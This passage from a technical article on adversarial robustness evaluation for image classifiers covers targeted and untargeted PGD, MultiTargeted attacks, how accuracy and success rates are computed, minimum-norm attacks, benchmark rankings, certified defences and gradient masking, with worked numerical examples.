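| Many steps, towards the least likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| One step, towards the least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |

Any error that a targeted attack finds also counts as a success for an untargeted attack, so a perfect untargeted search would never leave more images correctly classified than a targeted attack with the same budget. At ε = 16, the untargeted attack left 25.9% of images correctly classified, compared with 0.7% for the targeted attack, because it failed to find perturbations that existed within the budget.

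The least-likely attack left fewer images correctly classified with a budget of 2 than the untargeted attack did with a budget of 16. It was also stronger on all four networks that Kurakin and colleagues tested, which included a version of Inception v3 with a different activation function and the later Inception v4. On 1,000 images at ε = 16, the untargeted attack caused errors on 73% to 79%, and the least-likely attack on 99% to 100%.

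The two iterative attacks used the same step size and number of steps, so neither setting alone explains the difference. The untargeted attack wasn't limited much by its budget either, since raising ε from 4 to 16 improved its result by only 2.2 points.

The fault seems to lie in the gradient that it follows. For softmax with cross-entropy, the gradient of the true label's loss is

∂L(x, y)/∂x = Σⱼ pⱼ · (∂zⱼ/∂x − ∂z_y/∂x)

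where the sum runs over the wrong classes. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.999, the weights pⱼ in this sum add up to only 0.001 and the gradient is tiny. For an unlikely target, by contrast, the targeted update moves roughly along ∂zₜ/∂x − ∂z_y/∂x at full size. The sign function removes the difference in size unless the small values round to zero, in which case the pixels don't move. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure of several earlier attacks on one kind of defended network to such rounding.

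Rounding is a less likely cause here because Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 with label smoothing by default, which discourages a network from becoming fully confident. The direction of the gradient is a more likely cause. An untargeted gradient combines the effects of up to 999 other classes, which may push the same pixel in different directions, while a target class supplies one consistent direction.

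The one-step results fit this account. A single step towards the least likely class caused about as many errors as the full untargeted run at budgets of 2 to 8, so the true label's gradient may already give a poor attack direction at the clean image. But the one-step figures come from a separately trained copy of the network, and the comparison doesn't prove which feature of the gradient is responsible.

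When the untargeted attack succeeded at ε = 16, it usually pushed the true class out of the top five. The true class was the first choice on 25.9% of images and among the top five on 28.8%, so it ranked second to fifth on only 2.9%.

*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that the choice of loss can greatly change PGD's success rate on other networks too, and that no single loss is reliable enough on its own. For the Inception network, an evaluator who ran only the untargeted attack would have reported 25.9% accuracy at ε = 16, when the real figure was at most 0.7%.

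### Trying every target in turn

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, build an untargeted attack out of targeted ones. Their method, MultiTargeted, runs PGD once or more for each wrong class t and maximises

zₜ − z_y

the target's logit minus the true class's logit. It keeps any image that the model misclassifies. The target doesn't have to beat every other class, because once it has passed the true class the label is wrong, whichever class is on top. In the four-pixel example, the run aimed at truck would count as a success from ε = 0.167, when the answer becomes "dog".

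Gowal and colleagues explain the benefit with a three-class example in which the attacker can only move left or right. A version with made-up numbers has a position u between −1 and 1, and two wrong classes whose leads over the true class are

class 1: −0.6 + 0.5u

class 2: −0.6 − 0.8u

At the right-hand edge, class 1's score is still 0.1 below the true class's, so the attack can never produce class 1. Class 2's score is 0.2 above the true class's at the left-hand edge. Ordinary PGD on the margin moves towards whichever wrong class currently has the higher score. If it starts to the right of 0, it moves towards class 1, stops at the right-hand edge and fails.

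A random start therefore succeeds half the time, and two restarts succeed 75% of the time. MultiTargeted uses one run for each class, and its run for class 2 moves left from any starting point. In a harder version of the example, where class 2 comes closest only in a small part of the range, two ordinary restarts succeed 25% of the time.

Gowal and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, MultiTargeted always finds the best perturbation if it has at least one run for each wrong class and the allowed region is convex, as the usual L∞, L2 and L1 regions are. Each run maximizes one wrong class's lead over the true class. This lead is a linear function, so PGD can reach its maximum over the region from any starting point. The highest of these maxima is the best result that any untargeted attack can achieve. Ordinary PGD instead maximizes the largest of the leads, which can have a separate peak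 for each class, so it can stop at a lower one.

They also generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes. Where an error was possible, PGD with two restarts found one 96.16% of the time. It always succeeded when the attacker could reach both wrong classes, but only 92.39% of the time when the attacker could reach just one. With more classes, PGD again did worse when fewer wrong classes were reachable. A good classifier leaves few wrong classes within reach, so PGD becomes a less reliable test of robustness as the model improves.

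There is no such guarantee for deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues construct cases where ordinary PGD does better. They compared the attacks on networks trained to resist PGD, computing about the same number of gradients for each attack.

| Network | ε | Accuracy under tuned PGD | Accuracy under MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
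| Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% |

MultiTargeted's gains on CIFAR-10 are about half a percentage point, but the baseline was strong. Gowal and colleagues tuned ordinary PGD separately for each network and ran it with 180 restarts of 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10. They found that further restarts hardly helped, and that MultiTargeted with a single run per target beat hundreds of ordinary restarts. They attribute the MNIST result to that network's less linear behaviour near the test images, which makes the number of starting points more important than the choice of target.

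With 1,000 classes, trying every target takes a lot of compute, so Gowal and colleagues limited their MultiTargeted attack to the wrong classes with the highest logits. On three ImageNet networks, two such targets were enough to outperform tuned PGD at ε = 16/255. A network with added layers that remove noise from its internal activations seemed more robust than the same design without them under ordinary PGD, but the two were equally robust under MultiTargeted.

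The large gap on the undefended Inception v3 is harder to explain by attacks climbing towards an unreachable class. Carlini and Wagner's iterative attack reached even the least likely class on 98% of ImageNet pictures, at an average ε of 0.03, or about 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, so few classes can have been out of reach on that network at a budget of 16. The problem that MultiTargeted solves is probably more common on hardened models.

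### The cost of a target in larger images

A high-resolution image gives the attacker more values to change, which could affect how hard it is to reach a particular label compared with any wrong label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this by shrinking the same photographs to four sizes, from 64 by 64 pixels to 400 by 400. Comparing MNIST with ImageNet instead would have mixed the effect of size with that of subject matter.

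The researchers used three datasets: 15 kinds of vegetable seed (VegSeed), 30 kinds of food (Food-30) and pictures from ten AI image generators, where the task is to name the generator (ResynthDB). For each dataset and size, they trained 16 models, one for each combination of four architectures and four approaches to defence (one of which was no defence), and selected the model that was hardest to attack. They then ran PGD with a budget so large that projection had no effect, stopped as soon as the attack succeeded and recorded the distortion. For targeted attacks, they left out images that belonged to the target class or that the model already assigned to it.

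Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report the mean squared change per pixel value that an attack needed to succeed on 90% of images. The square root of the ratio between two of these figures gives the ratio of the perturbations' L2 lengths. The table uses this to show how many times longer the targeted perturbation was than the untargeted one, first for the average target and then for the hardest.

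| Dataset | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 2.0, 2.5 | 1.8, 2.1 | 1.5, 1.7 | 1.5, 1.8 |
| Food-30 | 1.9, 2.3 | 1.8, 2.2 | 1.7, 2.0 | 1.6, 2.1 |
| ResynthDB | 1.9, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.8 | 1.6, 1.9 | 2.0, 2.5 |

Reaching an average target took one and a half to two times the distance of an untargeted attack, and every target could be reached in practice from every true class. On the seed and food images, the extra distance mostly fell as the images grew. On ResynthDB it fell and then returned to its starting level. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suspect numerical fluctuations, because the perturbations in the largest images were extremely small. Another possible reason is that the hardest architecture to attack differed between 64, 256 and 400 pixels.

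The attack settings may also have affected the ratios. The researchers tuned the step size for the untargeted runs but fixed it for the targeted ones, which could exaggerate how much harder targeted attacks are. A weak untargeted search, like the one on Inception v3, would understate the difference.

They also prove a theorem that predicts a vanishing relative cost. It assumes that the classifier assigns at least a fixed share V₀ of all possible images to each class, and that no true class is packed too densely into a small region. A result from high-dimensional geometry then implies that most images lie close to every class. Compared with the theorem's untargeted distance, the attacker needs at most a fixed extra L2 distance to reach a chosen label:

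√(ln(1/V₀) / π)

With 30 classes of equal share, the extra distance a targeted attack needs is about 1.04, regardless of image size. For a given average change per pixel value, the untargeted distance grows with the square root of the number of values, so the extra distance becomes negligible by comparison in large images.

The measurements don't follow this pattern closely. Food-30 allows the cleanest comparison because the same architecture and defence were hardest to attack at every image size. Converted to L2 lengths, its untargeted distance rose from about 2.0 at 64 pixels to 5.2 at 400, and the extra distance for an average target rose from about 1.7 to 3.2. The extra distance was not fixed, but the ratio fell because the untargeted distance grew faster. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call the larger images easier to attack because they need a smaller change per pixel value. The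 total L2 length still rises because there are 39 times as many values.

The theorem's second assumption also looks wrong for real photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume each class occupies and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as the number of pixel values grows, so the theorem's bound is uninformative for real images. They did not determine whether the measured trend comes from geometry, the data or the design of the networks.

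The number of classes may matter as much as the number of pixels. In Carlini and Wagner's results, an average target on ImageNet required three times the L2 distance of the easiest target, compared with 1.3 times on MNIST, although the ImageNet images were far larger. ImageNet's thousand classes give an attack many more chances to find an easy error, but they don't make a randomly chosen label any closer.

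### Any error or a chosen one?

An untargeted attack is enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt a system, because any wrong answer will do. Someone trying to evade face recognition, for example, needs the system to return any name but their own. Impersonating a particular person requires a targeted attack, because the system must return that person's name. Kurakin and colleagues describe a possible case in which subtle markings on a face make the system report a different person, although people can still recognise the face.

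Malware detectors usually have two classes, so targeted and untargeted attacks on them have the same goal. The attacker wants a malicious file to be labeled "benign", which is the only wrong label available.

Many attackers fall between the targeted and untargeted cases because any of several wrong labels would serve them equally well. A person on a watchlist, for example, might accept being identified as anyone who isn't on it. Such an attacker can run a targeted attack on each acceptable label and keep the successful one with the smallest perturbation. An untargeted attack might stop at a label that doesn't help the attacker, while a single targeted attack might use a large perturbation to reach a difficult label when an easier one would do.

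Which errors matter to a defender depends on the harm they cause. In an untargeted ImageNet test, an attack succeeds if it makes the model confuse two breeds of sled dog, even though that error may not harm the user. Testing with random targets removes most of these trivial errors, but it also makes a model look more robust, because each attack has to reach one specific label out of the 999 incorrect ones.

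## How is an attack's strength measured against clean accuracy?

An attack is strong if, within its epsilon budget, it makes a model misclassify many of the images it would otherwise classify correctly. Evaluators report either the model's accuracy on the attacked images or the share of attacks that succeed. Both figures are hard to interpret without the model's clean accuracy, and the success rate also depends on which images the evaluator counts.

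### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of all N test images that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget:

robust accuracy = (images classified correctly after the attack) / N

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, define the success rate of an untargeted attack over a smaller group, the M images that the model classified correctly beforehand:

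attack success rate = (images correct before the attack and wrong after it) / M

If the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one, we can calculate the second figure from two accuracies:

attack success rate = (clean accuracy − robust accuracy) / clean accuracy

Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples and attacked it with a budget of 8/255. The first column gives their figures, and the other columns are derived from them.

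| Attack | Accuracy | Success rate, images first classified correctly | Error rate, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | | 12.7% |
| FGSM | 56.1% | 35.7% | 43.9% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | 42.7% | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | 47.5% | 54.2% |

Two papers could therefore describe the same run of 20-step PGD and report different success rates, 47.5% and 54.2%. The larger figure includes the 12.7% of images that the network misclassified before the attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, notes another convention, which counts any change from the model's original label as a success. Under that rule, an attack also succeeds when it moves an image from one wrong label to another.

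The assumption that no wrong answer becomes right is usually close to true, because an untargeted attack is designed to raise the loss for the true label. But a long step can overshoot and lower the loss instead. Suppose FGSM had corrected 50 of the 1,270 images that the network originally got wrong. Then 5,560 of the 8,730 correct answers would have stayed correct, and the success rate would be 36.3% instead of 35.7%.

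An evaluator can avoid the problem by leaving an image unchanged if the model already misclassifies it. This is consistent with how *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) formally defines robust accuracy, as the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Making no change is an allowed perturbation, so an image that the model already misclassifies counts as a failure. Computing this share exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method can do it efficiently in general. Any attack gives an upper bound, so the network's true robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most 45.8%.

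### Why clean accuracy has to stand beside it

A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" is right about 10% of the time. No attack can change its answers, so its robust accuracy is also 10% at every budget, and its attack success rate is zero, which would make it a perfect defence if success rate were the only measure. Training can produce such a model by accident. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks ended up giving every image the same class, although they could have been accurate with ordinary training.

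The success rate can also mislead in less extreme cases. A model with 50% clean accuracy and 45% robust accuracy loses only a tenth of its correct answers under attack, while Mądry and colleagues' network loses nearly half. Their network still classifies more images correctly, with or without the attack.

Robust accuracy on its own leaves out how the model performs when nobody attacks it. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, if attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack are not costly, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable. If q is the share of inputs that an attacker has perturbed, the model's overall accuracy is

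(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy

By this formula, a model with 95% clean accuracy and no robustness would outperform Mądry and colleagues' network if fewer than about 14% of inputs came from an attacker. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which favours the non-robust model if attackers choose the inputs where errors do the most harm.

### Scoring a targeted attack

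For targeted attacks, Dong and colleagues pick a random wrong class as the target for each image and count over all N images:

targeted success rate = (images given their target label after the attack) / N

This includes images that the model had already mislabelled as the target. With ten classes and a clean error of 12.7%, they would make up about 1.4% of the total.

We can't calculate the targeted success rate from accuracy, because accuracy doesn't show which wrong label the model gave. Two attacks might both leave 30% of images correctly classified, while one reaches its target on 60% of images and the other on 10%. Accuracy gives only an upper limit on that rate. The targeted attack on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network left 92.7% of digits correctly classified, so it reached its target on at most 7.3% of them.

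*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) reports both the targeted success rate and the remaining accuracy for an attack on AI-Guardian, a published defence. At an L∞ budget of 0.25, the attack produced the target label on 92% of images and reduced accuracy to 0%. The other 8% must have received a wrong label other than the target.

A success rate also needs a limit on the size of the perturbation to measure an attack's strength. Carlini and Wagner count a targeted attack as successful whenever it produces the target label, however large the perturbation. Their 100% success rates therefore show that the search always found a perturbation that worked, and the average distances between the original and perturbed inputs measure the attack's strength. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends reporting distances instead of success rates for any attack without a perturbation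 budget.

### Accuracy as a function of ε

Robust accuracy at one budget ε is a single point on a curve. An evaluator can plot the curve, whose shape is partly known in advance, by repeating the attack at many values of ε.

The curve starts at clean accuracy when ε = 0. It should never rise as ε grows, because every perturbation allowed by a small budget is also allowed by a larger one. It should also eventually reach zero. If pixels range from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 1 lets the attacker replace any image with any other, including one the model labels differently. The only exception is a model that gives every input the same label, whose curve is flat.

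If a measured curve breaks one of these rules, the attack has failed somewhere. For example, FGSM may fool a model at an epsilon of 0.05 but overshoot at 0.1, so accuracy appears to recover. An evaluator can correct this by reusing every successful perturbation at the larger budgets.

The original evaluation of AI-Guardian broke two of the rules. Every plot contained points where the attack succeeded less often as its budget grew, and the success rate stayed below 30% even at an L∞ budget of 2.0, twice the width of the pixel range. An attacker with that budget could replace the whole image, so the low success rate was evidence that the attack was faulty. The later result at 0.25 confirmed this.

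The curve also shows accuracy just past the chosen budget. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network at ε = 0.3. It stayed robust up to that value, but its accuracy under attack dropped sharply at slightly larger ones. A test at 0.3 alone would have missed this drop.

### Attacks that look for the smallest change

Repeating PGD at every budget is expensive. A minimum-norm attack offers a shortcut because it searches for the distance d at which each image first fails. Once the evaluator has these distances, the accuracy at any budget is a matter of counting:

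robust accuracy at ε = (images with d greater than ε) / N

Images that the model misclassifies from the start have d = 0. A curve of accuracy against ε built from these distances can't rise as ε grows. For example, if a test set has five images with distances of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09, clean accuracy is 80%, and accuracy falls to 40% at ε = 0.03, 20% at 0.06 and zero at 0.09.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced one of the earliest such attacks in order to measure how robust large classifiers are. It starts from the fact that a linear classifier's boundary is flat, so there is a formula for the shortest route to it. If f(x) is the true class's lead over another class and w is the gradient of that lead, the smallest L2 perturbation that closes the gap is

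δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

and its length is f(x) / ‖w‖₂. In the four-pixel example, cat leads dog by 1 and w is (2, −1, 3, −2), which gives a distance of 0.236. The distance to truck is 3/6, or 0.5, so DeepFool heads for dog.

A deep network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool applies the formula to a linear approximation, moves to the point it gives, and repeats from there. In the earlier one-direction example, where the margin was 0.5 − 20u + 160u², the first step goes to u = 0.025, where the margin is still 0.1. The next two steps go to 0.0333 and 0.0345, and the second of these matches the true boundary to four decimal places. The method needs few gradients, but *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that it is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation for a network.

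*Feature Squeezing* (2017) explains that Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack minimises the same kind of weighted sum as the attack by Szegedy and colleagues, with a binary search to choose the weight. The main difference is the misclassification term, which uses the gap between the target's logit and the highest other logit instead of cross-entropy. This term stops affecting the optimisation once the target's logit is the highest.

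Each new weight requires another optimisation. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, 2021) presents an attack that avoids this by adjusting the budget during a single run. The attack starts with an unperturbed image and no limit on the perturbation's size. One step moves the image towards a wrong label within the current limit. A second step adjusts the limit, lowering it as long as the model misclassifies the image. Alternating between these steps keeps the search close to the decision boundary. The method works for L0, L1, L2 and L∞ budgets.

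A fixed-budget attack such as PGD can also measure distances. Dong and colleagues run a binary search on ε for each image to find the smallest value at which the attack succeeds. The search assumes that an attack that works at one budget also works at every larger one. This is true of a perfect attack, but a real attack can fail by chance at one budget, which can make the search overestimate the smallest ε.

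All these distances are upper bounds, because a better search may find a smaller change. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports a median L2 distance of 3.24 with Carlini and Wagner's attack, but only 1.15 with a new one. The lower figure undercuts Mądry and colleagues' report that the model kept quite good accuracy at L2 budgets as high as 4.5. If half the digits can be misclassified with changes of 1.15 or less, accuracy at 4.5 can't be much above 50% and is probably far lower.

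*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) argues that attacks are hard to compare because some papers report the success rate at one budget and others report the median distance. Both measures describe the curve of robust accuracy against ε. The success rate at a chosen ε determines the curve's height there, while the median distance is the ε at which half the images have failed.

### Combining and comparing attacks

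Different attacks often fail on different images, so an evaluator who runs several should count an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. This gives a lower accuracy than the strongest single attack does, unless that attack succeeds on every image where any of the others do.

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) report both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*. They tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at an epsilon of 8/255, with and without a module called A3 that rescales the network's internal activations.

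| Test | Baseline | With A3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.04% | 84.37% | −0.67 |
| FGSM | 56.96% | 62.43% | 5.47 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.12% | 58.66% | 9.54 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.51% | 57.01% | 9.50 |
| Carlini–Wagner loss, 30 steps | 48.19% | 52.33% | 4.14 |
| Worst case per image over the rows above | 46.05% | 51.04% | 4.99 |
| AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks | 44.28% | 47.28% | 3.00 |

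The baseline's accuracy in the per-image worst case is 1.46 points lower than under the best single attack, 100-step PGD, so about 146 of the 10,000 test images withstood that attack but failed under another. Averaging accuracy over the four attacks would give 50.4%, which overstates robustness because an attacker can use whichever attack works on each image. Croce and colleagues list such averaging among the faults of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC.

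The choice of attack matters even more when comparing the two networks. A3 adds 9.5 points of robust accuracy under 100-step PGD but 3 under AutoAttack. PGD is evidently a weaker test of the network with A3 than of the baseline, so most of the apparent gain comes from PGD failing to find adversarial examples that AutoAttack finds.

Attacks also have to be compared using the same amount of computation, because a new attack with 1,000 steps might beat an old one with 50 only by running for longer. Computation is usually counted in passes through the network, forward or backward, so FGSM takes two and 20-step PGD takes 40. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues ran 102 attacks on the same models and images with the same compute limit. They also found five programming errors in the code for some of the attacks, and different implementations of the same attack gave inconsistent results, so a published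 ranking may reflect the software as much as the method.

AttackBench ranks attacks by the area under the accuracy curve. Each image adds 1/N to the curve's height until ε reaches its distance, so the area is the average distance over all images. A stronger attack finds shorter distances and leaves a smaller area. For a reference, Cinà and colleagues take the shortest distance that any of the attacks found for each image. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write the resulting score as

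optimality = (R − area for this attack) / (R − area for the reference)

Here R is clean accuracy multiplied by the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero, which is the area left by an attack that never succeeds. Suppose the reference distances are the five in the earlier example. Their average is 0.034, and R is 0.8 × 0.09, or 0.072. An attack that finds distances of 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.12 has an area of 0.036 up to the cutoff at 0.09. Its score is (0.072 − 0.036)/(0.072 − 0.034), or about 95%.

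A score of 100% means only that no attack in the pool did better on any image. If every attack in the pool performs poorly against a particular defence, an attack can score well and still miss most of the errors.

### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the images that a model might meet, so accuracy would vary somewhat with a different sample. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is

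√(p(1 − p) / n)

and about 95% of samples fall within two standard errors of the true value. For an accuracy of 45.8%, this gives a margin of roughly 1 point on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 3 points on 1,000 images. Smaller samples are common when attacks are slow. Dong and colleagues used all 10,000 test images for CIFAR-10 but only 1,000 for ImageNet.

Two attacks can be compared more precisely when they use the same images, because images on which they agree don't affect the difference. Suppose that, out of 10,000 images, 300 fool the model only under the first attack and 200 only under the second. The first attack is then ahead by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of about 0.4 points. Mądry and colleagues report accuracies of 45.8% under 20-step PGD and 46.8% under a 30-step attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss. That difference could also exceed its margin of error, but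 checking requires the number of images on which the attacks disagree, which the published totals don't include.

Testing on more images reduces sampling error, which can make the measured accuracy under attack too high or too low. It doesn't correct for a weak attack, which can only make that accuracy too high because it misses perturbations that would cause misclassification.

### Comparing models across budgets

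If one model's curve lies above another's at every ε, their ranking is clear, but curves can cross. Dong and colleagues found that changing the perturbation budget or the number of attack steps could change which of two defences looked more robust.

Scionis and colleagues measured how much the choice of budget affects rankings. They attacked 20 CIFAR-10 defences and 10 ImageNet defences on 1,000 images each. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved at least five places in the ranking as the budget varied. Some of these moves may mean little, since five of the models were within 1.6 points of one another at the customary budget of 0.5. But a much larger gap also reversed. At 0.5, a model trained only against L∞ perturbations had 71.1% accuracy and one trained against L1, L2 and L∞ together had 58.9%, but the second was ahead at larger budgets.

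Scionis and colleagues propose a Defense Optimality Index that avoids choosing one budget. It divides the area under a model's curve by the area for an imaginary best model, which withstands as large a change to each image as the best real model for that image. The two models score nearly the same, at 60.4% for the one trained against three norms and 59.5% for the other. The index still depends on the norm. The CIFAR-10 model that ranks first under L∞ ranks sixteenth of 20 under L2.

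The index removes the need to choose an ε, but it weights accuracy changes at large and small budgets equally. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area doesn't show where along the curve a model is robust, and that users should consider which budgets matter for their task. The scores also depend on the other models in the pool and on white-box gradient attacks that some defences can mislead.

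They also suggest a way to save computation. More searching can only lower a curve, so if a new model's curve after a short attack is already below an established model's curve after a long one, an evaluator can reject the new model without finishing the test. This is sensible for screening, but it doesn't prove that the established model is more robust, because its curve is also an upper bound that a better attack might lower.

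"Budget" can also refer to the attacker's computation. Dong and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of steps, and regard a defence whose accuracy drops after 100 steps as more resistant than one whose accuracy drops after 10, even if both end at zero. The difference matters little for security because, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* observes, there are few realistic situations in which an attacker can run 100 steps but not 1,000.

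The number of PGD steps matters to an evaluator who has to test many models with little compute. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* studied 42 pretrained image networks, each with a new final layer trained on 100 ImageNet classes. With an L2 budget of 0.25, ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its correct answers after 10 steps of PGD but only 8.4% after 200. DINO ViT-S/16 lost just 2 points between the two tests. The survival rate after 10 steps did not predict which networks would drop sharply by 200 steps (rank correlation −0.006).

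The proposed remedy is to record how the margin falls as well as whether the label changes. Let M be the clean margin over the nearest wrong class, and let L be the largest fall in that margin that a linear approximation predicts within the budget. The method then computes three numbers for each image:

slack = M / L

shortfall = (L − actual fall after one step) / L

drift = (fall after PGD − fall after one step) / L

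The remaining margin divided by L equals slack + shortfall − 1 − drift, and only drift depends on the number of PGD steps. In the earlier two-pixel example, the margin was 0.3 − 4a − b + 30ab and ε was 0.1, so M is 0.3, L is 0.5, and slack is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. FGSM lowers the margin by only 0.2, so shortfall is (0.5 − 0.2)/0.5 = 0.6.

| PGD steps | Largest fall in the margin | Drift | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
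| 2 | 0.2 (from the single step) | 0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.3 |

A large drift after a few steps shows that PGD already finds much more than a single step could, so a longer run may find still more. Across the 42 networks, the median drift after 10 steps had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the accuracy lost between 10 and 200 steps. The correlation was 0.882 on a separate set of networks and 0.819 under L∞.

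Seventeen of the 42 networks lost at least 20 points. If an evaluator could run the long test on only 11 networks, choosing those with the highest drift would select 11 of those 17, while choosing by survival rate would select 5, about as many as random choice would. The long test took 41 GPU-hours for the whole pool, and the short one took about 2.

Drift helps identify which models need a longer attack, but it doesn't estimate their accuracy after that attack. The evidence comes from general-purpose networks at a small L2 budget of 0.25, a twelfth of the 3.0 that Scionis and colleagues use for ImageNet. The main survival figures also track only one wrong class per image, so they can miss cases where the model chooses a different wrong class. When the researchers counted any wrong class, the correlation was still 0.797.

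## When does a failed attack show that a model is robust?

A failed attack is evidence of robustness to the extent that it would have succeeded if an adversarial example existed. PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness, such as rounding errors in the gradient, so a model that is easy to fool may still score well.

An attack gives an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and a proof can give a lower bound. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack fools it on 450 of those. Its robust accuracy is then at most 45%. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within ε changes the model's prediction for an image. If certificates exist for 300 of the remaining 450 images, robust accuracy is at least 30%. The other 150 images are unresolved, so a better attack could still lower the upper bound and a better proof could raise the lower bound.

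### What a certificate proves

A linear classifier is easy to certify. The earlier calculation for the four-pixel example is a certificate because it showed that no L∞ perturbation smaller than 0.125 can change the label.

Deep networks need other methods. One tracks the range of values each unit can take as the pixels vary within the budget. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a toolkit of the same name that uses such a method only for networks with fewer than a million parameters. For larger networks, it uses randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label.

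If the winning label has probability p under this noise, and p is above one half, no L2 perturbation shorter than

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the outcome of the vote. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. A perturbation slides the whole cloud of noisy copies sideways, and the most damaging arrangement is a flat boundary directly in its path. In that arrangement p fixes the distance to the boundary at exactly r, and the winning label keeps its majority until the centre of the cloud crosses over.

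With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, r is 0.58, which covers the usual L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Under L∞, the certificate covers only about 2.7/255, because changing all 3,072 values by that amount gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 0.58. It therefore doesn't cover a budget of 8/255.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the software estimates it from a sample and accepts a small chance of error. AUTO-ART offers samples of 100 or 1,000 copies. If all 1,000 copies receive the same label, the software can conclude that p is at least 0.993 with a 0.1% chance of error, which makes r 0.62. If the sample is 100 copies and all receive the same label, r is only 0.38. The certificate applies to the vote, not to the network that classifies each copy.

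Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, judged that certified defences could not yet match the measured robustness of adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 at large budgets. The comparison is slightly unfair to certified defences because it sets their guaranteed lower bound on robustness against the upper bound obtained from attacks. Certificates also depend on correct software, and Talluri cites a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established verification programs.

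### When confidence hides the gradient

Most models have no useful robustness certificate at the usual epsilon budgets, so evaluators rely on attacks. The main danger is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the model's gradients don't help an attacker find them.

Rounding alone can mask the gradients of a very confident model. Multiplying every logit of the four-pixel classifier by 40 changes no labels, because the order of the logits stays the same. But on the grey image, the cat logit's lead over the dog logit rises from 1 to 40, and the probability of dog falls to about e⁻⁴⁰, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

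The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the cat logit is the cat's probability minus 1, which should be −4 × 10⁻¹⁸. But 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computer rounds the cat's probability to exactly 1 and the derivative becomes zero. The derivative for dog, 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, is not rounded to zero because 32-bit numbers are much closer together near zero.

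The gradient that reaches the pixels then includes the dog logit but not the cat logit. FGSM changes the pixels to raise the dog logit, and happens to raise the cat logit even more.

| | Original classifier | Logits multiplied by 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits (cat, dog, truck) | 3, 2, 0 | 120, 80, 0 |
| Directions of the FGSM step | −, +, −, + | +, +, 0, − |
| Cat's lead over dog after a step of ε = 0.15 | −0.2 | 58 |
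| Label after the step | dog | cat |

The attack fools the first classifier but makes the second more confident, even though both are equally vulnerable. Once the lead exceeds about 104, the derivative for dog also rounds to zero, and the attack leaves the pixels unchanged.

Croce and Hein found the same fault in a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. Almost every entry of the model's input gradient was zero, and a 100-step PGD attack at ε = 0.031 was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant, which leaves every predicted label unchanged, made the same attack much more successful.

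### Two losses that avoid the problem

Carlini and Wagner's margin loss works with the logits directly:

highest wrong logit − true logit

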